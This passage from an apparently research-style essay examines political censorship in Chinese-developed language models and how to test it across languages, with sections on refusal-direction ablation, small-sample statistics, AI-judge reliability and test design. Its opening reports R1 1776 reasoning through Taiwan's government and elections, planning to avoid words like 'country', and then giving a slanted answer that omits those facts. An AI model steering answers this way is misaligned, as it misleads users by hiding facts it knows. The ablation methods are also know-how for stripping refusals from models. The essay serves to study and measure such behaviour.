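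One of R1 1776's replies suggests that missing knowledge isn't the whole explanation. In *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, a user posting as iliang asked the model in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country. The model's written reasoning listed Taiwan's own government, army and elections, then included a plan to avoid words such as "country" and "president" and to give an answer consistent with the Chinese government's position. The final answer left out those facts and described Taiwan as having no independent status as a country.

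Another user objected that this was not censorship, because American diplomatic documents also acknowledge the position that Taiwan is part of China. But acknowledging a position does not mean endorsing it, and the model went well beyond the documents the user quoted by adding that anything said or done to deny Taiwan's status as part of China violates international law.

The reasoning looks like a learned policy of steering the answer, since the model produced the relevant facts and then left them out. But this is only one exchange, and a model's written reasoning does not always show what caused its answer. The model could have picked up the habit from Chinese news articles, which follow similar rules about which words to use for Taiwan.

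In either case, ablating a refusal direction would probably not have helped, because the model did not refuse. Ablating a separate direction for steering, like the one in Qwen3.5-9B, might remove a learned policy, but a model that has mostly learned the government's account may need retraining on accurate Chinese text.

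## How can a comparison between languages mislead, and what would a sound test look like?

Much of the evidence on language gaps relies on a few dozen questions, AI judges and translated text. Any of these can produce a false gap or hide a real one. A sound test would compute a political direction in each language, test the effect of ablating each one on questions in both languages, and have people score the replies in their original language.

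### Small samples

By one of Frank's counts, GLM-Z1 refused three of 16 political questions in Chinese, or 18.8%. On a much larger set of similar questions, its refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 43%. This range is a 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples. If p is the observed rate, n the number of questions and z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

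With p = 0.1875 and n = 16, this gives 0.248 ± 0.182.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.4% to 38%, although a refusal rate cannot be negative. For a model that refuses none of 16 questions, it gives a range of exactly zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 19%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests in which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. (This is Desi Ivanova, not the researcher who tested Bashkir and Tajik.)

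GLM-Z1 refused none of the English questions, but only 16 of them were as harsh as the Chinese ones. If language made no difference, three refusals among these 16 English and 16 Chinese questions would all be to Chinese questions about 11% of the time. Frank's other table lists four refusals, which would all be to Chinese questions about 5% of the time. GLM-Z1's result therefore suggests that language matters but is not conclusive on its own.

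Phi-4's refusal count also differs between the tables, and human reviewers found no refusals in its Chinese replies. The automated count may have included some of its evasive replies.

Frank also screened 46 models through online services, measuring how much more often each model censored questions about China than matched questions about Western countries. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, the difference fell from 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind to nine points with 32. For Baidu's ERNIE, it rose from −50 points to 74.

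Frank attributes these changes to noise, since with eight questions, a single answer moves a rate by 12.5 points. But noise alone is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Kimi K2's. Probably the first eight questions differed from the rest, or the service or the scoring changed between runs.

A comparison can also mislead if the mix of topics differs between languages. Frank later found that Qwen3-8B refused all eight questions about Tiananmen but only one of 112 on other political subjects. At those rates, if a tenth of the English questions and a quarter of the Chinese ones concerned Tiananmen, the model would refuse about 11% in English and 26% in Chinese, even if it treated both languages identically.

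Models also tend to treat questions on the same topic alike, so these questions provide less information than unrelated ones. Frank's 16 Chinese questions cover eight topics, with two questions on each. The Wilson interval is therefore probably too narrow, because it assumes that the questions are independent.

### Judges and translated replies

AI judges can disagree with people about how much censorship there is. Frank checked his judges on 96 replies from ablated models. A person found evasion that favoured the government in 16% of them, Anthropic's Claude Haiku in 32% and Google's Gemini in 45%. Gemini caught nearly all the replies that the person considered evasive, but also flagged about 36% of the others.

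A judge like this can hide a real language gap even if its error rates are the same in both languages. Suppose 10% of a model's English replies and 20% of its Chinese ones are evasive. With Gemini's error rates, the judge would label about 42% and 47% as evasive, and the twofold difference would almost disappear. A judge that is stricter in Chinese would create a gap where none exists.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five AI models judge the same material in up to 25 languages, including Chinese. Agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yes-or-no verdicts were usually more consistent than grades from 1 to 5, which is a reason to be wary of small differences in steering scores.

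These figures understate how consistent some of the judges were. Every answer in the test was correct, and chance agreement is high when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 scored 0.14 on one set of questions, but it marked 98% of the answers correct, so its verdicts in any two languages differed only about 4% of the time. On maths problems, GPT-4o's verdicts differed about 20% of the time, which is more serious. Newer judges may do better, but researchers would have to check this for political replies.

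Such checks are often missing. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that used a judge in several languages without comparing its judgments with people's. Frank did compare his judges with people, and they agreed almost perfectly on replies about Tiananmen but often disagreed on replies about Uyghurs. Some of the 20 models he considered as judges refused to classify politically sensitive replies.

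Human readers can be inconsistent too. Frank's two reviewers agreed closely about evasion in the ablated models' replies (0.93) but much less about evasion in the replies in Chinese (0.40). The two groups of replies came from different sets of models, so language may not be the reason for the gap.

Translating replies before scoring them adds another source of error. Wang and colleagues translated all non-English replies into English for their classifier. Translation should preserve an outright refusal, but it may lose a hedge or a loaded phrase. If the software translates the official phrase "three years of difficulty" as "the Great Famine", the classifier receives a reply without the government's framing. Wang and colleagues checked how well translation preserved their prompts, but published no such check for the replies.

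### Wording and script

Even an accurately translated question may not be one a Chinese speaker would ask. A term that is neutral in one language may be blunt or politically loaded in the other, as some of Pan and Xu's pairs show. Similarly, Ivanova notes that no translation check can guarantee that a harmful request is equally harmful to speakers of both languages.

Even the script can change the result. Ahmed and colleagues sent each prompt ten times in Simplified characters and ten times in Traditional. Of the prompts refused at least once, about a third were refused in only one script. Some of this difference is probably random variation between replies, since the wording was the same.

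A comparison of Chinese and English also needs neutral questions as a control, like the random nouns that Ahmed and colleagues used. Suppose a model refuses 20% of political questions and 5% of neutral ones in Chinese, and 8% and 1% in English. The gap between the languages is 12 points on political questions and 4 points on neutral ones, so only 8 points of the political gap are specific to politics.

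### Directions from too few prompts

A direction depends on the prompts used to compute it. Frank first computed the direction for harmful requests from eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then repeated the work with 120 pairs. Its cosine with the political direction changed drastically:

| Model | With 8 pairs | With 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B (middle layers) | up to 0.45 | at most 0.06 |
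| GLM-4 (layer 6) | −0.11 | 0.93 |

With eight pairs, Yi seemed to represent political sensitivity and harm in almost the same way, while GLM-4 seemed to represent them differently. The larger set reversed both conclusions. The estimates of the harmful-request direction from the two sets had a cosine of 0.19 to 0.44, so ablating one would leave at least 90% of the other.

Random error is part of the reason. Each average includes some noise from the particular prompts, and the length of this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. In thousands of dimensions, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the true direction. If it is k times as long as the true difference, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about

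1 / √(1 + k²)

Suppose English and Chinese have exactly the same political direction, and that with eight pairs the noise is as long as the true difference. Each estimate then has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. Because their errors are independent, the two estimates have a cosine of only 0.71² = 0.50 with each other:

| Pairs per language | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between the two estimates |
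|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A researcher with eight pairs could therefore conclude that the languages have different directions even if they share one. To check for this, researchers can split the prompts in each language in half and compute a direction from each half. If the two English directions agree no better than an English and a Chinese one, the difference between languages may be only noise.

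The number of prompts does not fully explain Frank's results, though. When he repeatedly drew eight pairs at random from the larger set, 95% of Yi's cosines fell within a range 0.10 wide. His original value of 0.83 is much too far from 0.06 to be a typical random draw. The first eight pairs probably differed from the rest in content. They covered cybersecurity, violence and social engineering, while the larger set also included fraud, drugs and misinformation.

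Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions, but he computed his own political directions from only 24. A comparison between languages needs more than 24 pairs, and they should cover the same topics in both languages.

### Recognising refusals in Chinese

Researchers who detect refusals by their wording need a separate list of phrases for each language, and sometimes for each model. Wang and colleagues looked for replies beginning with 我 ("I") in Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese output. For Gemma 2 9B they added 很, the first character of the Chinese for "very sorry". The Qwen list alone would have missed refusals that start with this apology.

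Political refusals are harder to detect with Wang and colleagues' score. A canned reply may greet the user and suggest another subject without apologizing or using the word "I", and the score would count it as an answer. Their procedure would then discard the question before computing the refusal direction, which could remove many of the political refusals that the direction should capture.

Word lists can also misclassify genuine answers as refusals. Ahmed and colleagues included "obscene" in their list, which could flag an informative answer that described a banned term as obscene.

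Noels and colleagues detected canned replies by looking for identical replies to clearly different questions, which works in any language because it doesn't rely on particular words. For other refusals, they used an AI judge to compare each reply with the Wikipedia summary of the person asked about. The judge also made mistakes, such as labelling a reply as a refusal when Gemini had replied that there were two famous people named Michael Collins.

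The error rate can also vary between models. In his later experiments, Frank checked automated labels against human ones and found that the automated labels were right about refusals 97% of the time for Qwen3-8B but 88% for Phi-4-mini. More of the errors were missed refusals than false ones. If a method misses more refusals in Chinese than in English, it will understate censorship in Chinese.

### A sound test

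The test needs an open-weight model that refuses political questions in both languages, so that either language can be a good source for the ablation. GLM-Z1, which refuses only in Chinese, would be a useful second case.

Native speakers of each language would write half of the questions, and bilingual translators would translate each half into the other language. Both halves would cover the same topics at the same levels of harshness, and each question would have a matched neutral question. Researchers would use separate sets of questions to compute the directions, choose among them and test them. The Chinese questions would be in Simplified characters, with a Traditional version to check the effect of script.

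The test set must be large enough to produce many refusals before ablation. If ablation stopped all three of GLM-Z1's refusals, the 95% interval for the share of refusals it removes would run from 44% to 100%. If it stopped 40 of 50, the interval would run from 67% to 89%. At GLM-Z1's refusal rate of 19% to 25%, getting 50 refusals would take roughly 200 to 270 questions.

Researchers should not test only the questions that the model refused in a single run, because some of those refusals would disappear in a second run even without ablation. Asking every question several times, before and after ablation, would show how much the replies vary between runs.

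The researchers would compute one political direction from the English questions and another from the Chinese ones, then ablate each and test the model in both languages. Ivanova used the same design for harmful requests in four languages. Ablating random directions and unrelated ones, such as those for sentiment or formality, would show how much of any effect comes from disturbing the model.

For each combination, the researchers would report the share of refusals that ablation removes (the normalised effect), with an interval that allows for repeated questions and shared topics. They should compare the same questions before and after ablation, which makes large effects easier to detect. In one of Frank's experiments on harmful requests, 11 of 15 matched replies changed from refusal to answer and none changed the other way, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

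People who read the original language, and who do not know which direction the researchers ablated, would give each reply three separate scores:

- **Refusal:** whether the model declined to answer or changed the subject.
- **Accuracy:** how many facts from a prepared list it stated correctly, and whether it added false ones.
- **Steering:** whether it used the government's framing or left out key facts.

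Refusal and propaganda must be scored separately because a model that replaces every refusal with propaganda would have a perfect normalised effect and still be censored. Incoherent replies need a separate category so that damage to the model doesn't count as success. If AI judges match the human scores on a sample of replies in each language, they could score the rest.

A sound test should include reading the model's replies, because changes inside the model may have little effect on them. Frank found a component in Phi-4-mini that influenced later parts of the refusal process, but disabling it still left 32 refusals out of 33. Disabling ten components across several layers left eight.

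### What the results would mean

These invented figures show how the normalised effect might look in four cases:

| Result | English direction, English questions | English direction, Chinese questions | Chinese direction, Chinese questions | Chinese direction, English questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Separate mechanisms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| English is a poor source | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
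| No effective direction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Transfer from each language to the other would support a shared mechanism, provided that ablating the random and unrelated directions had little effect. Transfer should be judged against the effect of the target language's own direction. If the Chinese direction removes 60% of Chinese refusals and the English direction removes 55% of them, transfer is almost complete, even though many refusals remain.

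A shared mechanism might not be specific to politics, so researchers should check whether the model still refuses harmful requests after ablation. If it stops refusing those as well, the political directions probably act on refusal in general. Researchers could also add the English direction while the model answers neutral Chinese questions. If the model starts refusing them, the direction can cause refusals across languages as well as remove them.

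Separate mechanisms would be the better explanation if ablating each language's refusal direction greatly reduced refusals in that language but barely reduced them in the other. The case would be stronger if directions estimated from two halves of the same language's questions worked equally well, because a poor estimate would then be unlikely to explain the difference. If neither direction worked in its own language, the test could not show whether the effect transfers.

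Ablating the refusal direction from either language might stop refusals in both while the Chinese answers kept the government's framing. This would suggest that the languages share a mechanism for refusal, but not that they share one for steering answers toward that framing. To test steering, researchers could compute a direction in each language from steered and accurate answers, then repeat the comparison with accuracy and steering as the main measures.
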